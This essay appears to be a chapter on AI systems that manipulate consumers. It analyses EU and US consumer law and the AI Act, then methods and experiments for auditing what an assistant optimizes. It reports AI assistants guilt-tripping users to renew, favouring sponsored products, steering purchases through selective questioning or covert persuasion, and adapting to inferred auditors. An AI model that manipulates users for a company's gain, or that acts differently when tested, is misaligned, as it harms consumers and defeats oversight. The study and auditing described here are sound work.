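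The law already attributes intentions to companies. Ashton takes this as a sign that intent may not require a human mind, and also mentions crows that bend wire into hooks to reach food. Lasser-Chere and colleagues instead conclude from company law that courts solved the problem of responsibility by making institutions accountable, without having to show that a corporation has a mind.

Ashton expects a workable definition of intent in algorithms to make it harder for owners to claim they didn't know what their systems were trying to do. If a company could easily have discovered that its assistant was guilt-tripping users to get renewals, the assistant's intent would be a poor excuse for the managers who chose its reward.

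## How consumer law and the EU AI Act define manipulation

A regulator trying to stop a company from guilt-tripping people seldom has to prove that any person or software intended the guilt trips. Under the main consumer laws of the European Union and the United States, the legality of a practice depends mostly on its likely effect on the people who encounter it. But these laws also limit which techniques count, and a few provisions depend on what the company knew. Each law therefore combines process, outcome and intent criteria, in different proportions.

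### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The EU's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) applies to almost everything a business does to win or keep consumers. Its general rule prohibits practices that both fall short of professional diligence and materially distort, or are likely to materially distort, consumers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care people can reasonably expect from an honest trader.

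A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, even if she ends up no worse off. An honest discount doesn't qualify because it changes decisions without impairing the ability to make them, and a confusing form doesn't qualify if it changes nobody's decision. The decision can be about keeping a product or using a contractual right, which includes the learner's choice about cancelling.

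The streak reply would probably be lawful, because an ordinary adult can read that she has practised for 90 days, think about it overnight and still cancel in the morning. If assistants A and B send this reply to the same people, the general rule also applies equally to both, because neither of its conditions depends on the assistant's objective.

More specific rules cover misleading and aggressive practices. A practice can mislead even if every fact in it is correct, provided that the overall presentation is likely to deceive people and change what they decide. The directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair includes materially inaccurate claims about the risk to a consumer's personal security. The alarm advertisement is not on the blacklist because its figure of 41 burglaries is accurate, but an authority could still argue that its selective presentation gives a false picture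 of the risk.

Aggressive practices work through harassment, coercion or undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on someone. Authorities consider whether the trader was aware of, and exploited, a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Suppose an assistant infers from a learner's messages that she was recently widowed, and tells her that the mascot can't bear to lose her too. If no employee has read the conversation, the directive, which dates from 2005, doesn't settle whether the software's inference makes the company "aware". The blacklist bans a similar appeal, telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger if they don't buy, but the mascot's message isn't about a job or livelihood.

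Courts can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. They judge the practice by its likely effect on the *average consumer*, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This is a legal standard, and no survey can establish who meets it. If a practice targets a particular group, courts consider the average member of that group instead. A special rule protects people whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them vulnerable in a way the trader could foresee.

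The "average consumer" standard seems to describe someone who would see through most manipulation. In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, 2024), Italy's Council of State asked the EU Court of Justice whether the standard should allow for people's limited rationality. An Italian lender had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Italian competition authority thought this framing could make borrowers believe they needed both, and treated the practice as aggressive.

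The Court kept the traditional definition but accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. It also held that offering the two products together is not always unfair. An authority that finds the practice unfair in a particular case may, within limits, require the lender to leave some time between the two signatures. So a regulator could present evidence that people hate losing streaks, but would still have to show that a particular message was likely to impair their choice. The ruling makes psychological evidence relevant without making every use of a bias unlawful. That seems about right, since ordinary practices such as pricing something at €9.99 also use a bias.

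### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, borrows the directive's idea of material distortion but adds a list of techniques and a requirement of harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains the provision using the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. Four conditions must all hold: a company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it; the system deploys a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique; the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour; and the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The guidelines also require a plausible causal link from the technique through the behaviour to the harm.

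Subliminal techniques include images that flash past too quickly for people to notice. According to the guidelines, manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. The Act still protects someone who notices such a technique but can't resist it, so manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. The ban can also cover deception that nobody intended. But it doesn't cover a chatbot that misleads people by hallucinating if its provider has warned them that this may happen.

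The Commission's first draft, in 2021, covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. The final version added the words "or the effect", so it also covers unintended distortion. It applies to any kind of decision, whereas the directive is limited to decisions about products and services. A chatbot that persuaded someone to stop taking her medication could break the Act even if it sold her nothing.

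"Purposefully" is harder to interpret. It describes the technique, while "the objective, or the effect" describes the distortion. A lawyer could therefore argue that somebody must have chosen a manipulative technique on purpose, even if the resulting distortion was an accident, because otherwise the word would add nothing. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives this reading some support, because it discusses when an intention to distort behaviour can be assumed and excludes distortion that comes from outside factors beyond the company's control. But the same recital also says that the company need not have intended significant harm. One could even attach the purpose to the AI system, since grammatically the system deploys the technique. Lasser-Chere and colleagues worry about this last reading.

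The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission's guidelines apply the ban even if neither the provider nor the deployer meant to cause harm, unless the result was incidental and the company had taken appropriate measures to prevent and mitigate it. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the Court of Justice could still prefer the narrower reading.

The difference matters if a company's chatbot learns from real customers' ratings to encourage gamblers, as Williams and colleagues' model did with simulated users. Nobody chose the tactic, so on the narrow reading the company may not be liable. On the Commission's reading, the company would have to argue that the result was incidental and that it had taken suitable precautions.

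I don't think "incidental" should cover behaviour that training rewarded, because engineers can often foresee such an incentive. The term better fits a one-off guilt trip copied from a novel. A company that cites a filter as a precaution should also show what the model learned afterwards, because a filter can lead a model to learn a different tactic, as happened with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant.

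Significant harm may be the hardest condition to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the guidelines consider how severe, lasting and widespread it is, how it accumulates, and how vulnerable the affected people are. However many people are affected, the effects on individuals must be significant. Paying for an unwanted year of language lessons would be unlikely to qualify. An app that gradually isolated a depressed user might, but somebody would have to trace the harm to the app's technique. The guidelines also suggest that an emotional appeal falls outside the ban if it is transparent and accurate, which would allow a chatbot to frighten a man with chest pains into calling an ambulance.

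Article 5(1)(b) also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. One of the guidelines' examples is an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with predatory financial products. Loneliness isn't one of the listed grounds, so an app that exploited it would normally be banned only if it fell under Article 5(1)(a).

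A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No fine for manipulation under Article 5 seems to have become public by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how a court will read "purposefully".

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, comes closer to regulating ordinary app design. Its Article 25 forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A breach requires neither intent nor significant harm. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), a court in Bamberg found in February 2025 that a company had breached this article by combining framing, nagging and a mislabelled decline button.

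But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers. EU laws also use different words for the same designs, including "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate" and "subvert". Goodwin (2025), another law firm, says this has caused confusion.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would repeal the directive and move its substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states' governments can still change the proposal, and companies would have 12 months to comply after the law entered into force. In the accompanying memorandum, the Commission argues that the directive was written for a market without today's data and attention economy, personalisation or digital subscriptions.

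Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that this closes the gap left by Article 25, because it applies whatever the trader's business model. The proposal has no special definition of a manipulative aim. It would make any breach of its new digital rules unfair in itself, so an authority that had shown an interface was likely to manipulate consumers would not also have to prove a lack of professional diligence.

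A new blacklist would ban some designs outright. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), its ten entries include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the list because regulators would no longer need a complex legal assessment for each case. The streak reply is a single attempt, so the ban might not cover it. The ban would be more likely to cover an assistant that pleaded with the user to stay after each of three goodbyes. The Commission could add designs to the list without a new law, but a list still works better for buttons than for a chatbot, which can phrase the same plea in many ways. Article 29 may help, since it would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the digital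 rules.

Another clause, Article 3(3), would cover companies that earn money from attention by treating continued use of a service as a transactional decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as confirming an interpretation that had already developed under the directive. Staying to hear a companion chatbot's "one more thing" would count as a decision that a trader must not distort, even though the people who stayed bought nothing.

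The proposal is milder on addictive features. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and a separate one to protect children would be the first EU laws to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions. Article 17 recognizes that endless scrolling, autoplay, streaks and certain interactions with AI can encourage compulsive use. Companies would mainly have to let adults switch such features off. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered having them off by default but decided against it, partly because this might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to opt in.

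Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, defended the choice by saying that many adults like such features, and mentioned streaks for exercise and language learning (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Her example is very close to assistant A. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat in the European Parliament, replied that companies should not shift the responsibility onto users. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens expects another round of "stupid cookie banners".

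Virkkunen is right that a ban would take streaks away from people who want them. But an off switch does not distinguish between A and B. It protects a learner who knows the streak is bad for her and finds the setting, but does little for one who has come to fear losing it. A better compromise might be to ask learners whether they want a streak before they have one to lose.

The rules on personalisation are narrower still. Article 12 would ban advertising based on sensitive data, such as health data, and personalised advertising to people the trader knows are minors. Meineck (2026) complains in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* that other profiling for advertising would stay legal, even when it sorts people by wealth or low self-esteem. An alarm company could therefore still target the man who searched for burglaries, as long as its advertisement did not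 mislead him. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 omits it.

Article 13 would prohibit harmful personalised prices for minors and vulnerable consumers, but only where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer belongs to one of these groups. Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out, which is sensible for privacy. However, the prohibition would not apply when software singles out vulnerable people without the trader's knowledge. For example, a pricing system might charge vulnerable people more because they like red, much like the model that learned to pick out gamblers by their favourite colour.

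The proposal also contains rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf, but Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect consumers well when they use such agents. One difficulty is that an agent may choose for its user, so a seller could influence the purchase without influencing the person. Tests that depend on how a message affects someone's judgement work poorly in such cases.

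### Deception and unfairness in American law

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react.

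Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Congress added this test in 1994. An injury can be substantial even if it is small for each person, as long as it affects many people. A million unwanted subscriptions could therefore matter much more under this test than under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which requires significant harm to individuals. Under the FTC's 1980 unfairness statement, emotional effects do not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so a guilt trip is easier to challenge if it makes someone pay than if it only makes them miserable.

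Neither test requires intent. A company that believes its own false claim can still deceive people, and a badly designed cancellation page can injure them even if nobody meant it to. Knowledge can affect the remedy, though, because the FTC generally has to show that a company knew or should have known it was breaking a rule before it can collect civil penalties.

*FTC v. Amazon* shows how internal documents help a case even when the law does not require proof of intent. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. According to the complaint, Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war, and customers had to go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. The FTC also alleged that managers had slowed or rejected clearer designs because these hurt the company's results.

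In September 2025, Amazon settled with the FTC for a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. In its announcement, the FTC quoted internal remarks that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and that unwanted subscriptions were "an unspoken cancer". These remarks suggest a bad conscience, but they are also evidence of the practice's effect. If employees knew that customers were signing up by mistake, the company can't easily argue that its design was clear. Records of a clearer design that reduced sign-ups are even more useful, because they provide a counterfactual test of how customers behaved when they understood what they were buying, one the company has already run. However, some of the lost sign-ups may have come from people who found the clearer page less appealing.

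The FTC has begun to look for similar records about companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from user engagement, and how they develop and approve characters. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. The question about engagement concerns the operator's aim, so the answers might help explain the clingy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues could record only from outside the companies.

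California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, specifically regulates companion chatbots. An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The bill as introduced would also have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but the legislature dropped that provision. As a result, the law does little about a chatbot that discloses that it is AI and then pleads with its user to stay.

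### Why the law relies on likely effects

| Rule | What the company does | Effect required | Intent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, general rule | Acts without professional diligence | Likely to impair and change an average consumer's decision | Not required | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive AI techniques | Impaired and changed decision, as aim or effect | Not required, on the Commission's reading | Significant, at least reasonably likely |
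| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Designs or runs a platform's interface | Deceives, manipulates or impairs free choice | Not required | Not required |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Designs or runs any trader's interface | Likely to deceive, manipulate or distort | Not required | Not required |
| FTC Act, deception | Makes a claim, omits something or misleads in another way | Likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material | Not required | No separate proof |
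| FTC Act, unfairness | Any commercial practice | Causes injury, or is likely to | Not required | Substantial, not reasonably avoidable, not outweighed |

Intentions are hard to prove, and a careful company can keep them out of its emails. Likely effects are easier to establish from outside the company, for example by showing a cancellation page to a few hundred people and asking what they think it means. A court that considers likely effects also doesn't have to wait until many consumers have lost money.

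Deterrence is another reason not to require intent. If lack of intent were a defence, a company would benefit from not finding out what its chatbot had learned. It could train the chatbot to increase renewals, never read the conversations, and truthfully deny having planned to guilt-trip customers. Liability for likely effects gives the company a reason to check what the chatbot does. It also avoids the philosophical dispute about whether software can have intentions.

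But the law then has trouble with attempts at manipulation that are unlikely to work. These rules might allow the chatbot that covertly argued about economic policy, even if it had been selling something. A regulator who bans a streak message for its effects may also have to start again when an assistant optimized for renewals replaces that message with a different one.

The larger problem is that an assistant can choose a different message for each person. Suppose assistant B has ten messages, each of which raises the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points in a different tenth of its users and has no effect on the rest. If a regulator tested any one message on a random sample of users, it would find an average effect of 2 points and might not think the message worth pursuing. But B has learned which message works on each user and sends her that one, so every user's chance of renewal rises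 by 20 points.

The Future of Privacy Forum acknowledges that the average consumer may be an unhelpful standard for highly personalised messages. However, in its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission accepted that an authority could judge a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the one person who received it. The directive's definition of a commercial practice also includes a course of conduct. A regulator could therefore treat B's way of selecting messages as the practice and compare it with sending everyone the same reply, which would reveal the 20 points. The regulator would still have to show that the messages impaired people's judgement, because ten well-chosen good reasons could have the same effect.

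Some reformers want to replace the division between average and vulnerable consumers. In a 2021 report for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues argued that everyone is vulnerable in digital markets, because the trader controls the environment and knows far more than the customer. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds. According to Ströbele Romero, the Danish parliamentarian Christel Schaldemose told a committee that most people can be cheated online.

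The proposed Digital Fairness Act partly addresses this problem by including personal circumstances in its definition of vulnerability, along with age, disability and credulity, but the circumstances must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A bereavement might qualify, but an ordinary lonely evening probably would not. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, suggests that the law state that a trader who exploits digital asymmetry or vulnerability breaches professional diligence. This would shift attention from the customer's weakness to the trader's use of it. Courts would still have to distinguish exploiting people from serving them, because a tutor that knows when a learner is tired and offers her a shorter lesson also uses an advantage in knowledge.

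### Access to optimization data

Regulators could judge how B selects messages much better if they had the company's records as well as transcripts, which show only the messages B ended up sending. The most useful records would be the reward B was trained on, the experiments that compared different messages, and a log of what B knew about each user when it chose.

Some authorities can already demand such material. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms on request. The Commission can also order access to the algorithms themselves, and approved researchers can apply for data to study systemic risks. Smaller companion apps fall outside these rules. The AI Act gives authorities access to the training and testing data of high-risk systems, but an assistant that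 answers cancellation requests is unlikely to count as high-risk. For most other systems, authorities must rely on general powers to demand documents. The FTC can order companies to answer questions, as it did with the chatbot makers, or obtain records during a lawsuit.

Helberger and colleagues proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that a trader accused of exploiting its advantage would have to show that its practice was fair. The company behind assistant B might then have to disclose its experiments or lose the case. European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2025) argues that manipulation is built into companies' data infrastructure and business models as well as their interfaces, and wants enforcement to address these underlying structures. If so, an inspector who examines only the interface will miss much of the manipulation.

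Goodwin's *From Dark Patterns to Fair Play* reports sceptics' view that a Digital Fairness Act would duplicate existing law more than it would streamline enforcement. The European Commission's own review partly supports them, since it found that the existing consumer directives remained relevant and necessary, but it also found gaps and legal uncertainties. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that current law often prohibits deceptive design, but points out that such designs have spread anyway.

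The sceptics have a good case about the prohibitions, since the directive could cover most of the manipulative messages discussed so far and American law was enough to get $2.5 billion from Amazon. Their case is weaker on evidence. The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 and quoted some of the most damaging remarks only after the documents emerged in the run-up to a trial. It could also examine a cancellation process whose steps anyone could click through and count. An assistant that writes a new message for each customer has no such fixed process to examine, and there may be no embarrassing emails either, because no employee had to think of the guilt trips. The company's records of its experiments and rewards would then be the main evidence of why people stayed. Requiring companies to keep these records, and to hand them over when an authority has grounds for suspicion, would make the existing prohibitions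 much easier to enforce while adding little to what companies are forbidden to do.

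## Testing what a system is optimizing

Even a complete record of what an assistant said may not reveal its objective, because many objectives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a shop's AI assistant recommends kettle K over kettle L. K suits the customer, costs more than L, and pays a commission to the company that runs the assistant. The assistant would recommend K whether it aimed to serve the customer, earn commission or sell whatever costs most. To tell these aims apart, we need situations in which they lead to different recommendations.

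| Situation | Aim: customer's benefit | Aim: commission | Aim: highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| K suits her, pays commission and costs more | K | K | K |
| K suits her and costs more, but L pays commission | K | L | K |
| L suits her, but K pays commission and costs more | L | K | K |

An assistant that recommends K, then L, then K matches only the commission column. But the columns cover only the candidates we thought of. The same three answers fit an assistant that seeks commission on kettles but not on prams, and one that seeks it only when the customer seems unlikely to complain. Each new test can eliminate some candidates, but others will always fit the results of every test so far.

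Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is a method for inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons the answer is usually not unique. A reward that is the same whatever the agent does fits any behaviour. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change what the agent should do. Two quite different rewards may also both favour what the agent did, as with K.

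In theory, choosing the tests makes it much easier to identify what an agent is optimizing. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers giving an agent every possible task, including tasks where we add known rewards of our own. Two candidate rewards, θ and θ′, would then be indistinguishable only if θ − θ′ were the same constant in every situation, and such a constant never affects a choice. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, under some conditions, watching two agents with the same reward can be enough if they weight the future differently.

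An evaluator can apply the idea of adding known rewards by raising the commission on K until the assistant switches to it from L. Suppose similar customers later rate L at 5 and K at 3. If the assistant switches at $4, it is treating $4 of commission as worth about 2 points of customer satisfaction. This is more informative than knowing only that commission matters, since a company could truthfully say that its assistant considers both commission and satisfaction, however heavily it weighs commission.

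These results assume that the agent does what is best by its own reward, but real assistants make mistakes. An assistant that tries to help may overrate kettles with long product descriptions. If the makers of those kettles also pay commission, the assistant will seem to want the commission. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. In the extreme case, an assistant that perfectly pursues commission acts exactly like one that hates commission and always does the opposite of what it wants. We dismiss the second explanation because of what we know about how people build assistants, which is a reason to look at how they built this one.

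An evaluator seldom needs to identify exactly what a system is optimizing. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given use. For example, if the remaining possibilities are that a system is optimizing for commission on all products or on all products except prams, someone buying a kettle should distrust its advice either way.

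### A commission test

Suppose an outside researcher wants to know whether a shopping assistant favours a $300 air purifier because of the commission. The purifier helps people who are allergic to pollen but does nothing for damp walls. The researcher varies three things, one at a time:

- whether the operator earns a commission on the purifier
- whether the customer seems susceptible, by adding either "I'm happy to shop around" or "I've had an awful week and can't face comparing things"
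- whether the product suits the customer, who has a problem with either pollen or damp

The commission is the hardest of these for an outside researcher to change. A cooperating manufacturer could pay it only in randomly chosen weeks. Without that cooperation, the researcher could compare similar products whose manufacturers do and don't pay commission, but this is weaker evidence because manufacturers who pay may also have better products or reviews.

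Suppose the researcher holds 1,000 conversations with the commission and 1,000 without it, and the assistant recommends the purifier in 34% and 22% of them respectively. The gap is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would vary by chance, is

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 1,000) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8 to 16 points. With only 100 conversations in each group, the standard error would be over 6 points, and the same gap might well be chance.

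The result shows that the assistant's recommendations are sensitive to the operator's payoff. It doesn't show that the assistant used a manipulative technique, or even that anybody got bad advice. The eight combinations, with 250 conversations each, tell us more. They might look like this:

| Customer | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pollen, happy to shop around | 40% | 42% |
| Pollen, awful week | 40% | 46% |
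| Damp, happy to shop around | 4% | 10% |
| Damp, awful week | 4% | 38% |

The averages are still 22% and 34%, but most of the gap comes from tired people with damp walls. The commission adds 34 points for them, compared with 6 for people who have the same problem but are happy to shop around. The difference between those two effects is 28 points, with a standard error of about 4. Among people with pollen allergies, the changes are small enough to be due to chance.

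A different table would give the same averages. The commission might raise recommendations from 40% to 64% for everyone with a pollen allergy and leave them at 4% for everyone with damp. That assistant also responds to the payoff and should disclose the commission, but it sells purifiers to people who can use them. The first assistant sells them to people who can't use them, mostly those least able to check.

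Even the first table doesn't show how the assistant does this, so the researcher has to read the conversations in the last row. The assistant may claim that a purifier dries out walls, which is deception, or it may tell the customer that she deserves to stop worrying and should just order the purifier. The counterfactual test identifies which conversations to read, but the researcher still needs a process criterion to judge what the assistant does in them.

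A result of zero wouldn't rule out the influence of commissions, because the assistant may have learned from past commissions to push purifiers in general and may keep doing so in weeks when they earn no commission. Detecting such a habit requires comparing differently trained versions of the assistant.

### Experiments with sponsored products

The closest real experiments put the sponsorship in the system prompt, the operator's instructions to a model, which users normally don't see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The prompt encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines, which the researchers chose at random for each trial. The models had to choose between recommending a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight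 more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models that the commission was 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price, and that the customer had anything from $400 to $200,000. They fitted the results with a formula that we can write as

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price / customer's wealth) + γ × (commission in dollars)

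Here α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β measures how much it responds to the cost to the customer, and γ measures how much it responds to the company's commission. Most models responded to the cost to the customer. They responded less consistently to the commission, and for some of them γ was negative. Wu and colleagues caution that models which nearly always recommended the sponsored flight had little room to recommend it more often.

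*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, using 100 trials for each combination of commission and wealth. Averaged over the four wealth levels, the model recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time with a 1% commission and 63% with a 20% commission. The standard error of that difference is under 3 percentage points, so a 12-point effect would have been hard to miss. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points.

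The models' response to customers' wealth doesn't show that they put customers ahead of commission. Rich customers are also more likely to buy an expensive ticket, so a model optimizing only for sales would respond to wealth too. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the customer could afford only the cheaper flight. The models recommended the sponsored flight just 21% of the time on average, and their reasoning included the point that the customer was unlikely to buy it. A better test would use a poor customer who has promised to book whatever the assistant suggests and pay by credit card. A model optimizing only for sales would then recommend the expensive flight, even though the cheap one would be better for her.

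The results also fit a model that follows a suggestion to favour sponsors, whatever they pay. Nobody had trained these models on commission, so the experiments measure how they respond to an operator's stated aim. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, both recommended sponsored flights *more* often in nearly every condition. So an operator's instructions, even good ones, are poor evidence of what a model will do.

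The number of recommendations counted can depend heavily on which model does the counting. Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same 1,000 replies from ten open-weight models. One classified 47% of the replies as recommending the sponsored flight, another 65% and the third 71%. This 24-point spread is twice the gap in the purifier example. Using the same judge for both groups removes much of the problem, as long as the judge makes similar errors in each.

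In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the effect on 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book from a catalogue of Kindle titles. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so sponsored books were no more suitable than the others on average. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

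| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Placed them high in search results | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The second and third rows differ only in what the researchers told the chatbot to do, so the extra 34 points come from that instruction. Evidence of this kind is rarely clearer, but the researchers needed control of the chatbot to get it. Salvi and colleagues themselves say that auditing these systems is hard without access to their objectives and logs.

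The study also shows why sensitivity to a sponsor isn't the same as harm. Participants could trade their book for $1, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot were no more likely to do so than the others. Once they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

### Influence before the recommendation

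A sponsor may influence a recommendation through the questions that come before it. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, separated the model that questions a customer from the model that recommends a product, and told only the questioner which product was sponsored. In one example, headphones B are more comfortable, but headphones A are better on a feature the questioner never mentions. The questioner asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two simulated customers truthfully answer "comfort", and the recommender suggests B to both. B is right for the first customer, who cares most about comfort. The second cares most about the unmentioned feature, and on Li's scale she would get 0.76 from A and only 0.53 from B.

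The two transcripts are identical, and nobody in them says anything false. The recommender also works properly, giving sensible advice based on what it knows. A tester who kept the questions fixed and told only the recommender about the commission could find no effect, so the test has to vary the commission from the customer's first message onwards.

Li ran 40 test cases with simulated customers. When the questioner was told that the platform would benefit from one product but was instructed only to stay helpful, the recommender made the same choices as after neutral questions, picking the sponsored product 40% of the time. When the questioner was instructed to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, that share rose to 70%. Twelve of the 40 simulated customers ended up with a worse product and none with a better one. The study is small and artificial, and the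 harmful version needed an explicit instruction, so it shows that the method works but doesn't establish whether any shop uses it.

Li also had a language model check 20 of the manipulated conversations. It rated every recommendation as consistent with what the customer had said, but it flagged all 20 conversations when it assessed whether the question had covered the real trade-off between the products. So a judge may catch this method, but only if someone has it check the questions as well as the recommendations.

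### Testing a live assistant

An outsider has less control over a commercial assistant than these researchers had over theirs. Many audits send questions through an API, the connection software developers use, because it is convenient and lets them choose the model. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the API is a fair substitute for the website. They submitted 117 product-advice requests that real people had written to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, three times each, each time sending the same request to the matching API a fraction of a second later.

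On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12% of their combined source sites, and Gemini's shared 15%. The websites' answers also varied between attempts. Across the two chatbots and Google's AI Overviews, 27% to 40% of the questions got an answer calling some product "the best" in some but not all of three attempts. A single screenshot of a bad recommendation is therefore weak evidence, and a test run through the API may not show what customers see.

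Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked every question in a fresh browser, without logging in and without any earlier conversation. This is the right way to compare products fairly, but it removes almost everything the assistant might use to adapt to a person. An assistant that pushes purifiers on people who have seemed tired for a month would pass this test, because it would have no earlier conversations to draw on.

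The researcher could create accounts with long histories, perhaps by having language models play the customers. But Li describes simulated users as unreliable stand-ins for real ones, and Akbulut and colleagues warn that tests with them are only as good as the simulation. For example, a simulated customer who never gets bored or annoyed may let an assistant try tactics that would drive a real one away. Real volunteers could share their conversations instead, though they may be warier than most people.

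Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) links the results of political-bias tests to models adapting to whoever they infer is asking.

### What the company's records add

The company can start with the reward. Suppose its records show that the shopping assistant earned 1 point for each customer who was satisfied a month later and 0.05 points for each dollar of commission. A $20 commission earned as many points as a satisfied customer. The company can determine this incentive exactly without reading any conversations, although the assistant may not have learned to act on it.

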